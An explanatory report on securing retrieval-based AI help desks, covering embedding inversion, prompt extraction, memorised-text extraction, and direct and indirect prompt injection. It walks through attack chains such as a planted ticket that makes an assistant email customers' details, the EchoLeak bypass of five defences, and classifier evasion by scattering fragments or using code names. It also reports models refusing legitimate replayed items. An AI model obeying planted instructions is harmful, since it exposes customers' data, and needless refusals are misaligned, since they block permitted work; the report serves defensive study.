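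Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding random noise to the retriever's similarity scores. In the earlier example, the refund policy scored 0.97 and the charger manual 0.60. With their formula and ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 1, so the manual could easily rank first.

They also claim that this noise is enough to satisfy the definition, which seems wrong if answers can contain retrieved text. Suppose the recall notice's wording appears in 90% of answers to a question when the notice is in the store, and never when it is absent. The probability on the right of the formula is then 0, so δ would have to be at least 0.9. To meet the definition with a small δ, a system has to combine many documents so that no single document determines the answer. This works well for statistics about patients but badly for a help desk, where the return period appears in only one document and the system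 would have to hide it.

Reported losses in output quality from privacy defenses vary widely. Liu and colleagues cite a system by Abouelenein and Torki that applies differential privacy when building the store. It cut membership inference accuracy from 70.2% to 53.6%, close to guessing, and lowered answer accuracy by 2.6%. That loss is modest, but the attack was not very accurate to begin with. Another system added noise to the model's word predictions, and at its strictest settings the text became unusable.

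*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that privacy loss also accumulates with each answer. One system in Liu's survey permanently retires a document once it has used up its privacy budget. At the help desk, the refund policy would probably be among the first documents retired, because customers ask about it so often.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from, so a company should protect them as carefully as the source documents, even though they look like meaningless numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who has a copy of the embeddings and can run the same embedding model as the company. The attacker uses a trained program called Vec2Text, which guesses the text behind an embedding, embeds the guess, compares the two embeddings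 and corrects the guess, then repeats the process. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words) exactly, though longer passages were harder to recover.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Jha, Zhang and colleagues, describes a later attack that doesn't require running, or even identifying, the company's embedding model. Different models position texts similarly relative to each other, and the researchers used this similarity to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model they had. The translations revealed the texts' subjects and some personal details, but usually not the exact wording.

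Liu and colleagues describe two attacks from 2026 that exploit the index. The first recovers text from deleted embeddings. Many indexes only mark an embedding as deleted and keep it until someone rebuilds the index, so a customer's erased ticket may still be recoverable. In the second, the operator of a database server watches the path each search takes through the index. This attack revealed 18.3% of the links between neighbouring documents, and the operator didn't need to look at any embeddings.

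Encrypting embeddings can help prevent leaks. One method in Liu's survey scrambles embeddings but preserves the distances between them, so search still works. It cut Vec2Text's score for matching wording from 83 to 12 out of 100. That shows protection against Vec2Text, but Jha's method relies on the pattern of distances, which this encryption preserves, so testing it against Jha's method would be more informative. A low score can also mean that the attack was weak. In an experiment with clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered almost nothing even from unprotected embeddings.

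*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes related schemes that rotate or otherwise transform each group's embeddings, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. A rotation leaves every distance within the group unchanged, so it is safer to rely on these schemes to separate searches than to hide text.

For many companies, theft of the index is a more pressing danger than inversion. The index usually holds the original passages alongside their embeddings, so a thief who copies all of it can read them. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found none that dealt with protecting this stored text. Inversion matters most when a company sends embeddings without the text, for example to an outside database service. The help desk should encrypt both the text and the embeddings, restrict access to them,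 and rebuild the index after deleting anything sensitive.

### Comparing four controls

| Control | Passages drawn out by queries | Presence of a document | Text rebuilt from embeddings | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant separation (each customer or department can search only its own data) | Protects other tenants' passages, but a user can still copy their own | Protects other tenants' documents | Limits a theft to one tenant if the indexes are separate | Duplicate storage, or a check on every search |
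| Encryption | No protection, since the system decrypts the text to answer | No protection | Strong if the thief lacks the key | Little for stored files, but searching encrypted embeddings is slow |
| Added noise | Blurs single facts, including ones users need | The only one of the four with a formal guarantee | Makes reconstruction less accurate | Worse answers |
| Query limits | Slow the attacker down | Little protection, since 5 to 30 questions are enough | No protection, since the attacker works on a stolen copy | Inconvenience to heavy users |

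Query limits are easy to add, but an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. Copying half of the help desk's 50,000 documents would take about 10,400 queries at the best rate Coşğun and colleagues measured, which was 208 queries for 500 documents. With a limit of 50 queries a day per account, that would take 208 days with one account but about two days with a hundred. It would take longer if each query yielded fewer new documents in a larger store, and less time if the attacker wanted only the documents on one subject. A query limit is therefore mainly useful as a supplement to tenant separation, and it works better if opening an account requires a real purchase.

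### Hidden instructions and memorised text

Permission checks on documents do not protect the developer's instructions or the descriptions of the assistant's tools, which are in the prompt in every conversation. A user can simply ask for them. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2024), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tried simple requests on 11 models and often recovered the hidden instructions. An attacker needs only the chat window, and can check a result by asking in several ways to see whether the answers agree. A filter that blocks exact copies of the instructions fails if the model translates or encodes them. Developers should assume that users will read the instructions, and should keep passwords and access rules in ordinary code.

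Earlier turns of a conversation are also part of the prompt. If an employee loses access to a file during a conversation, the file's text may still be in the history, so Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again at every turn. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that logs and saved answers can also reveal data to administrators or outside services that never had permission to see the documents. If the help desk saves answers to common questions for reuse, it must also save the permissions behind each one, or a customer may receive an answer written for an employee.

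Models can also repeat text from their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) prompted four commercial models with the opening of a book and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96% after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web, whereas a support ticket would normally appear once.

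If the help desk rents a model that was not trained on its tickets, this attack cannot reveal them. The risk arises if the company fine-tunes the model on old tickets, especially if training repeats the same examples several times. No permission check can then separate one customer's data from another's, because all of it has shaped the same weights. Arceo and Narsing note that a separate model for each tenant would restore the separation but would cost too much to be practical on a large scale. The company can instead remove names, addresses and order numbers before fine-tuning, and keep facts about individual customers in the document store, where software can check who is asking and staff can delete them.

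## Resisting hostile instructions from users and retrieved text

Permission checks control which documents reach the model, but not how those documents affect its behavior. A help-desk employee may be allowed to read thousands of tickets written by strangers, and any of those tickets, like any question a customer types, can contain an instruction to the model.

### Who writes the text and who suffers

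| Attack | Who writes the text | Who usually suffers | Example at the help desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation | A customer obtains instructions for turning battery packs into a weapon |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The company | A customer poses as a supervisor and obtains a refund that the rules forbid |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone other than the user | The user, other customers or the company | A stranger's ticket makes the assistant email out customers' addresses |

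Jailbreaks and direct injections both come from the user. A jailbreak overcomes refusals that the supplier trained into the model, while a direct injection overrides instructions that the developer put in the prompt. The company can suspend the account responsible for either. In an indirect injection, the hostile instructions come from retrieved text, so the user has usually done nothing wrong, and the attacker may have planted them weeks earlier.

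Some cases fall between these rows. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) mentions a website that secretly adds instructions to any text a visitor copies from it. A visitor who pastes that text into a chatbot becomes the victim of an attack they entered themselves.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, define an attack by who its victim is. A software project that tells its own agent to skip a bug report is configuring the agent, but a stranger who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. Because the wording can be identical, software that examines only the words cannot always distinguish configuration from an attack.

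### From a customer's ticket to an unwanted email

Suppose an attacker opens a ticket about a dead charger. It starts as an ordinary complaint and ends with a fake internal procedure, under which whoever handles charger complaints should email the affected customers' details to a supposed quality-control address that belongs to the attacker. The software indexes this ticket like any other.

A few days later, a support employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's charger complaints. The retriever returns the planted ticket and four genuine ones. All five pass the permission check because the employee is allowed to read them, so the prompt now contains the false procedure along with four customers' names and addresses.

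Usually the model will just write the summary. If it also follows the procedure, it outputs a tool call with the attacker's address as the recipient and the customers' details as the message. The code that carries out tool calls checks that the request is well formed and that the assistant is allowed to send email. Both are true, so it sends the email, and the employee sees an accurate summary.

This attack only has to work on the model, whereas a false answer has to convince a reader, who may notice that something is wrong. The attacker has used the company's email account and the employee's right to read tickets without having access to the account or the tickets.

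Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in February 2023, when most people assumed that only the person typing could attack a chatbot. They showed that invisible text on a web page could control Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the chatbot beside the page. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, and noted that an attacker might only need to give the model a goal, because it could work out some of the steps itself. They also described how an email assistant could spread an attack by reading a planted message and sending it on. Their demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible, but did not measure how often they would succeed.

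### Five boundaries in the EchoLeak attack

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal confidential data from it by sending an employee one email. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it from Aim Labs' disclosure. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the data had to leave through the answer on the employee's screen.

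| Boundary | What it should have done | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of sources | Keep outsiders' text away from internal files | Copilot put the email and the files in the same prompt |
| Injection classifier | Block emails containing commands for the assistant | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from answers | The filter recognised one way of writing a link, and the answer used another |
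| The employee's click | Keep data in place unless someone follows a link | The answer contained an image, which the software loads automatically |
| List of approved sites | Load images only from trusted addresses | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address it was given |

The stolen text was part of the image's address, so requesting the image sent the text to the attacker. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

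Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, about four months after receiving the report, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Aim Labs proved that every step of EchoLeak worked, but no company is known to have lost data. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, though it is more accurately described as a demonstration on one.

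The classifier was the only one of Microsoft's defences that had to interpret language. The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary code with gaps. Programmers can close such gaps for good, for example by making the filter recognise every form of link, whereas a classifier retrained on this email might still miss a reworded one. But EchoLeak shows that a rule enforced by code can still be unsafe, because the list of approved sites was wrong and the browser applied it exactly as written.

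### What people plant on the web and on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo looked for real attacks on GitHub, where many projects now use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. They searched about 143 million issues (bug reports and requests), proposed changes and comments, including every public issue and proposed change created between June and September 2026. They were looking for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent receives. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. They narrowed these to 2,281 items with text meant for an AI agent, using two language models, a comparison with each project's templates and a manual review.

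| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering the style or content of what an agent writes | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting agents or making them identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Only one in 3.3 million items contained an attack, but some attacks were carefully prepared. More than half addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the project's configuration. The most common goal was stealing passwords and access tokens. When the researchers checked again on 10 November, the hidden text was still online in 34 of the 43 cases, including in reports that maintainers had closed.

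Some of the 43 may not have been criminal. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove a flaw exists, and eleven came from one account and tried to get agents to promote that account's projects. The count also excludes attacks written in visible text, so the true number could be much higher.

Studies of the wider web found a similar mixture. Nakibly and Babo cite *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or 13 per million. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes searching Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google looked for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent, and had people check the results.

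Most of the instructions Google found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep agents away. A few pages contained mostly crude attempts to steal data or delete a visitor's files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not say how many pages it contained, so the increase could be a handful of experiments or thousands of attacks.

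Nakibly and Babo saw one live agent obey a harmless hidden request to identify itself, but neither they nor Google observed whether any of the attacks worked on a live agent. An attack causes harm only if an agent reads the instruction, the model follows it, and the surrounding software allows the action. To estimate how often models follow such instructions, Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five current models with imitation tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out all or part of 8 attacks (19%), while GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models carried out none.

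Zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 6.7% at 95% confidence, and the researchers tried each attack only once on each model. They also wrote their own instructions for the agents, which may have offered more or less protection than the real ones.

The published attack rates are too far apart for the help desk to plan with. At GitHub's rate, a help desk that receives 200 new customer texts a day would see one attack every 45 years. Nakibly and Babo also cite the study of CVs that found hidden injections in about 1% of them, and at that rate the help desk would see two a day. The help desk may resemble the CV screener more than GitHub, because a customer who wants a refund, like a job applicant, can gain directly from fooling the software.

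### Marking or removing outside text

The simplest defence is to put each email, ticket or web page in a marked block, as in the CV example, and tell the model to treat the contents only as information. The software must also delete any copies of the markers from the outside text, because an attacker could otherwise close the block early and add text that appears to come from the developer. Nakibly and Babo protected their own classifiers this way because they had to read thousands of suspected attacks with them.

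Reddy and Gujral recommend marking as one response to EchoLeak but do not test it. Since markers only influence the model's predictions, a planted paragraph that sounds like company procedure may still affect its output.

Software can also remove text that people cannot see. When Nakibly and Babo deleted the hidden comments, none of the 43 attacks worked on any model. On GitHub this would also delete the instructions that projects write for their own agents, so the researchers recommend filtering by author. Customers have little reason to hide text in a ticket, so the help desk could delete all of it with almost no drawback. Deleting hidden text would not stop the false procedure in the earlier example, which was visible.

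### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to give instructions different priority depending on where they came from. OpenAI's order is system (the model's supplier), developer, user, then tools, which include retrieved documents. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the i-th source's instructions, starting with the highest priority:

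Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this set is not empty; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model considers each source of instructions in order of priority and ignores a source's instructions if no response could satisfy both them and the instructions it has already accepted. For example, if the developer forbids refunds above the purchase price and a user demands double that price, the model follows the developer's rule because no response can satisfy both.

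The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but a planted instruction may not conflict with any other. If the developer has not said who may receive email, the model can summarise the complaints for the employee and also email the attacker, so the rule allows the ticket's instruction. If the developer has restricted email to the customer who opened the ticket, the two instructions conflict and the rule excludes the ticket's. OpenAI's tests of indirect injection are broader than the rule because they cover any planted instruction that diverts an agent from the user's request. Even so, developers should explicitly state limits such as who may receive email.

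Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with an important rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. Another model wrote a message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule and revised it several times based on whether it worked. Ordinary code then graded the response, so GPT-5-Mini could not earn credit by persuading a grader. To discourage needless refusals, some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, such as one for a password labelled as not confidential.

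| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Score on harmless requests from one outside test | 91% | 90% |
| Conversations judged better than those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| Score for matching users' preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training reduced failures against human attackers by about two thirds, but the model still failed in 12% of the tests. Its accuracy on science and mathematics questions did not fall, although it became somewhat less pleasant or useful in ordinary conversation.

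### Screening with detectors

A detector can examine the input before the model reads it, the output before anyone receives it, or both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Some attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering fragments of a question through a computer program. Others had the model use code names for chemicals, so the answer looked harmless by itself.

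The newer version checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. Doing this with a large classifier takes a lot of computation, so a lighter check covers all traffic and passes suspicious conversations on to the large classifier. In the final design, the lighter check is a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed to write its answer. This design used less than a fortieth of the computation needed to apply the large classifier to everything. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while the original system had refused 0.38%.

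The researchers also paid people to attack the system. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found a method that drew full answers to all eight test questions.

The evidence is weaker that reading both sides together stops more attacks. Testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 to the first version of the newer one. If the two systems were equally secure, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts outside the paid programme also broke an intermediate version.

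A detector can make a successful jailbreak less useful. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer.

If an injection detector also flagged only 0.05% of harmless cases, the help desk would see about one false alarm a day among its 2,000 proposed actions. The rate will probably be higher, because an injection detector has to distinguish planted instructions from the requests that fill ordinary tickets, while a weapons classifier looks for a few subjects that customers hardly ever raise.

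Nakibly and Babo reviewed 1,019 GitHub items that the stronger of their two classifiers had labelled as attacks, and confirmed only 32 of them. The classifier had put the other 11 confirmed attacks in a milder category. Searching for suspicious phrases also produced mostly false alarms (116 of 123 matches), many from people discussing prompt injection.

A model's own refusals can be just as disruptive. In the replayed attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 did not answer 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not answer 16. These count as successful defences, but the legitimate work was not done. With the hidden text removed, the models still refused 6 and 4 items respectively. If a help-desk assistant behaved this way, an attacker could block the weekly summary of charger complaints by filing one suspicious ticket.

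### How models released in 2026 score

Schneier reports that attackers in Gray Swan's test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The success rate was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another supplier. OpenAI's models barely improved between versions, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

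OpenAI's tests average over attacks by its automated attacker, GPT-Red, so their percentages are not comparable with Gray Swan's. Sol failed against 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in these tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The gap may exist partly because a direct attack usually contradicts a stated rule, while an indirect one can just add a step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its September model failed against 0.21% of indirect attacks, about an eighteenth of Sol's rate.

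A good score on a supplier's test does not guarantee good results elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest indirect failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests, at 2.94%, yet it was the only model to obey any of the GitHub attacks. Terra's failure rate in OpenAI's tests was slightly higher, at 3.32%, but it obeyed none of the GitHub attacks. The GitHub test was small and improvised, but a company that chose Luna because of OpenAI's figures could have made a mistake. Small models are also a natural choice for agents that must read every new ticket, because they are cheap to run.

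Added software can lower the rates further. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios when two extra layers were active, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. The benefit varies with the safeguards used. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older set reduced attack success only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

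OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance has improved too, with GPT-6 Astra doing better than earlier OpenAI models. It tested Astra without the classifiers that protect the public service, against attackers who could change tactics during a conversation. Astra passed a run of several attempts only if it resisted every one.

### Whether a low success rate is enough

Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who calls Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and finds this more exciting than its other scores. The improvement is important for anyone deciding whether to use an agent at all. Companies let people handle refunds even though people make mistakes and fall for fraud. If a model resists nearly every attack and saves a great deal of work, refusing to use it until it is perfect could do more harm than the attacks would.

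Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" for security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and may need to succeed only once. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also denies that anyone can solve the problem and move on. On this view, a security boundary must hold for every input, as a parameterised query does, and a success rate describes only the attacks that someone has tried.

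They disagree partly about measurement. Test attacks may be weaker than those a determined criminal would develop, and adaptive testing can help to show whether they are. But if everyone agreed that 0.2% of attacks on the help desk would succeed, and attackers planted 1,000 tickets a year, the company should expect two successes a year. If each led to a wrongful refund of $50, the expected annual loss would be $100, and few managers would give up the assistant over that. If each leaked the customer database at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss would be $2 million.

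The success rate would have to be under one in a million to bring the expected loss from leaks below $1,000 a year. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about three million attack attempts with no successes, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

Willison's argument is therefore strongest where one success does lasting damage and attackers can keep trying with little effort. It is much weaker for small refunds, which the company can cap and absorb. "Effectively worthless" is also too strong as a general verdict, since a filter that stops 99% of attacks on the refund tool prevents 99% of the loss if attackers do not try more often in response.

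Cherny's optimism is easier to accept for an assistant that can make only small, reversible mistakes than for one that can email customer records to any address. In the second case, the company gets the savings while customers bear much of the harm from a leak. Even if fewer attacks succeed, the company must still decide how much risk is acceptable to take on its customers' behalf.

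## Limiting what a deceived model can do

A company should plan for some injections to succeed, however low the success rate falls. If the model follows the instructions in the planted ticket, the harm depends on three things the company controls: which tools the model can use, what data it can read and which of its requests ordinary code will carry out.

### The lethal trifecta

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is at risk of data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. For example, an agent that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instruction.

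The help-desk assistant has all three, since it reads customers' records, forum posts and tickets, and it can send email. Removing the email tool might not be enough. Willison counts anything that makes a web request as a way to send data out, including an image that loads automatically or a link that someone clicks, and EchoLeak used an image. A single connector can also provide all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public bug reports and private code, and publish proposed changes that contained the private code.

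The trifecta doesn't cover an attacker who wants a refund, because no private data has to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both cases by widening two of the three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

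The rule becomes easier to follow if the help desk splits its assistant by task.

| Task | A | B | C | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from manuals and forum posts | Yes | No | No | Keep customer records and tools out of the session |
| Summarise the week's complaints for an employee | Yes | Yes | No | Remove the email tool and block outside links and images |
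| Email a recall notice to everyone who bought a charger | No | Yes | Yes | Use only staff documents and the order database |
| Refund a customer who asks for one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Have code check the order, card and price, or have a person approve |

The restriction in the second row would have stopped the earlier attack, in which a false procedure in a ticket made the assistant email out customers' details. The assistant might still have treated the procedure as genuine, but it could not have sent the email.

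An agent can also change its properties during a session if it cannot change back. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the internet and loses its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Saved memory makes this harder, because a note saved from a hostile ticket can bring untrusted text into a later session.

### Harm with only two properties

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower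 risk".

Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but someone has to decide what counts as sensitive. Suppose the assistant can post answers in the public forum but has no access to customer records. Planted text could make it post dangerous battery advice under the company's name. Because the forum holds no secrets, a developer could easily leave it off the list of sensitive systems.

The other pairs leave gaps as well. An agent with A and B but not C can mislead the employee who reads its summary, and Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an answer. The rule is useful for finding the worst combinations early in a design, but a design that passes still needs checking.

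### Removing permissions the task does not need

Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, up from sixth in 2025. It can arise when a developer, for convenience, connects the assistant to the company's email system with a general tool that can write to anyone, although the help desk replies only to customers. Narrower tools remove most of the attacker's options without relying on the model's judgement.

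| Convenient tool | Narrower tool | What a deceived model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Send any text to any address | Reply to the customer who opened this ticket | The choice of recipient |
| Pay any amount to any card | Refund one item on the logged-in customer's order | The choice of amount and card |
| Run any query on the customer database | Look up the status of one order | Access to other customers' records |
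| Edit any help article | Propose an edit for its owner to accept | The power to rewrite official policy |

In each row, software fills in the dangerous value from a source the attacker cannot write to. The recipient comes from the account that opened the ticket, and the amount comes from the order. The company should also give each task its own credentials. If the summary tool and the refund tool share one login, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the summary tool can also issue refunds.

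### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data

Narrow tools work well for a help desk with a handful of routine tasks, but an employee's assistant needs more freedom. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), introduced in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.), is an attempt to provide that freedom safely. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it extends the dual-model pattern he proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a planning model sees the user's request and can use tools, while a separate model with no tools reads all outside text.

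Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the customer in ticket 812 the right manual. The planning model writes a short program before anyone opens the ticket:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(812)
product = reading_model("Which product is this about?", ticket)
address = reading_model("Where should we reply?", ticket)
manual  = find_manual(product)
send_email(to=address, attachment=manual)
```

CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python and its own interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits its labels, so `address` is labelled as coming from an untrusted ticket. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule that email may go only to trusted addresses.

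Suppose ticket 812 contains a malicious instruction to email out the customer list. The instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that does this and the planning model never reads the ticket. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design built on CaMeL, an injection that reaches the reading model can only change the value of a variable.

The attacker could therefore try to change `address`. The original dual-model pattern would send the manual to whatever address the reading model returned, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues identified. CaMeL's interpreter detects that the address came from the ticket and either blocks the email or prompts the employee for approval. A better program would take the address from the customer's account, so the employee wouldn't need to be prompted.

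The attacker could also change `product`. The customer would then receive the wrong manual at the right address, and the interpreter would find nothing to block.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark for tool-using agents with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark's security problem.

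*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on an extended version of the benchmark in which several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it. The study set no policies on the data, so the improvement came from fixing the plan alone.

CaMeL also takes time and upkeep. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than prompt-based defences and filters, partly because it writes whole programs where an ordinary agent writes one tool call. Someone has to write the policies and revise them whenever the business changes. If the policies are too strict, employees get many approval requests, and Willison worries that they will tire and approve everything.

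CaMeL is also limited at the help desk because it needs a plan before it reads the data, while an employee may want the assistant to read a ticket and do whatever it requires. The plan can include branches for foreseeable cases, such as a refund or a replacement. The ticket's contents can determine which branch runs but cannot add a new one, so an unusual complaint may not fit any of them.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trustworthy. This is reasonable when the user is an employee, but much less so when the user is a customer, who may be the attacker. A dishonest customer can get "refund all my orders" into the plan by asking for it, without any injection. Only the policy on the refund tool can then block the refunds, so that policy has to be safe against malicious plans as well as malicious data.

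### When one agent instructs another

Many companies use a coordinating agent that delegates work to specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator passed a summary to a notification agent.

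The first two agents kept to their plans. But when the coordinator put the summary inside its written request to the notification agent, the untrusted text lost its label, and the notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers' remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. This reduced attack success on their benchmark from 0.2% to zero, but the agents completed fewer tasks, with a smaller drop for stronger models. The small improvement understates the problem, since an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. The researchers also argue that nearly any system with more than one agent and a source of untrusted text lacks the guarantee unless the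 agents preserve the labels.

### Simpler patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They ask instead which limited agents would still be useful. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate example.

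| Pattern | How it works | Possible use at the help desk | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Send a customer a link to their last order | Get the wrong item picked |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Read a ticket, then reply to its owner | Change what the reply contains |
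| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted result, such as yes or no | Count tickets that mention overheating | Falsify the result for its own document |
| Dual model | The planner handles placeholders for text it never reads | Forward a fault description to the repair team | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Find and send the right manual | Change values inside the program |
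| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into an action | Turn a question into a price lookup, then answer from the result alone | Influence which lookup runs |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation. The recommendation suits the help desk, which also has to deal with dishonest customers. In their example, a customer asks for a car quote and adds text designed to obtain a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and software then deletes the request, so the demand for a discount never reaches the model that writes the quote.

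The map-reduce pattern resembles the earlier defence of answering from each passage separately, but its protection comes more from restricting the output. A yes or no cannot carry an instruction to the next model. It also discards almost everything the customer wrote, so the pattern suits counting and sorting better than conversation. The argument for all six patterns is based on their design and ten case studies, without measured attack rates.

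### Microsoft's labels for agents

In May 2026, Microsoft added a related defence, FIDES, to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES comes from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a research paper by Costa and colleagues. Under FIDES, each piece of text has one label for trust and another for confidentiality. When the agent combines texts, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports.

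In the demonstration, a planted bug report contains instructions for the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents publicly. Even if the model obeys, reading the file marks the session as private. The tool for public comments accepts only public material, so the framework blocks the comment or refers it to a person. The file-editing tool cannot run while untrusted text is present. Both checks work even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

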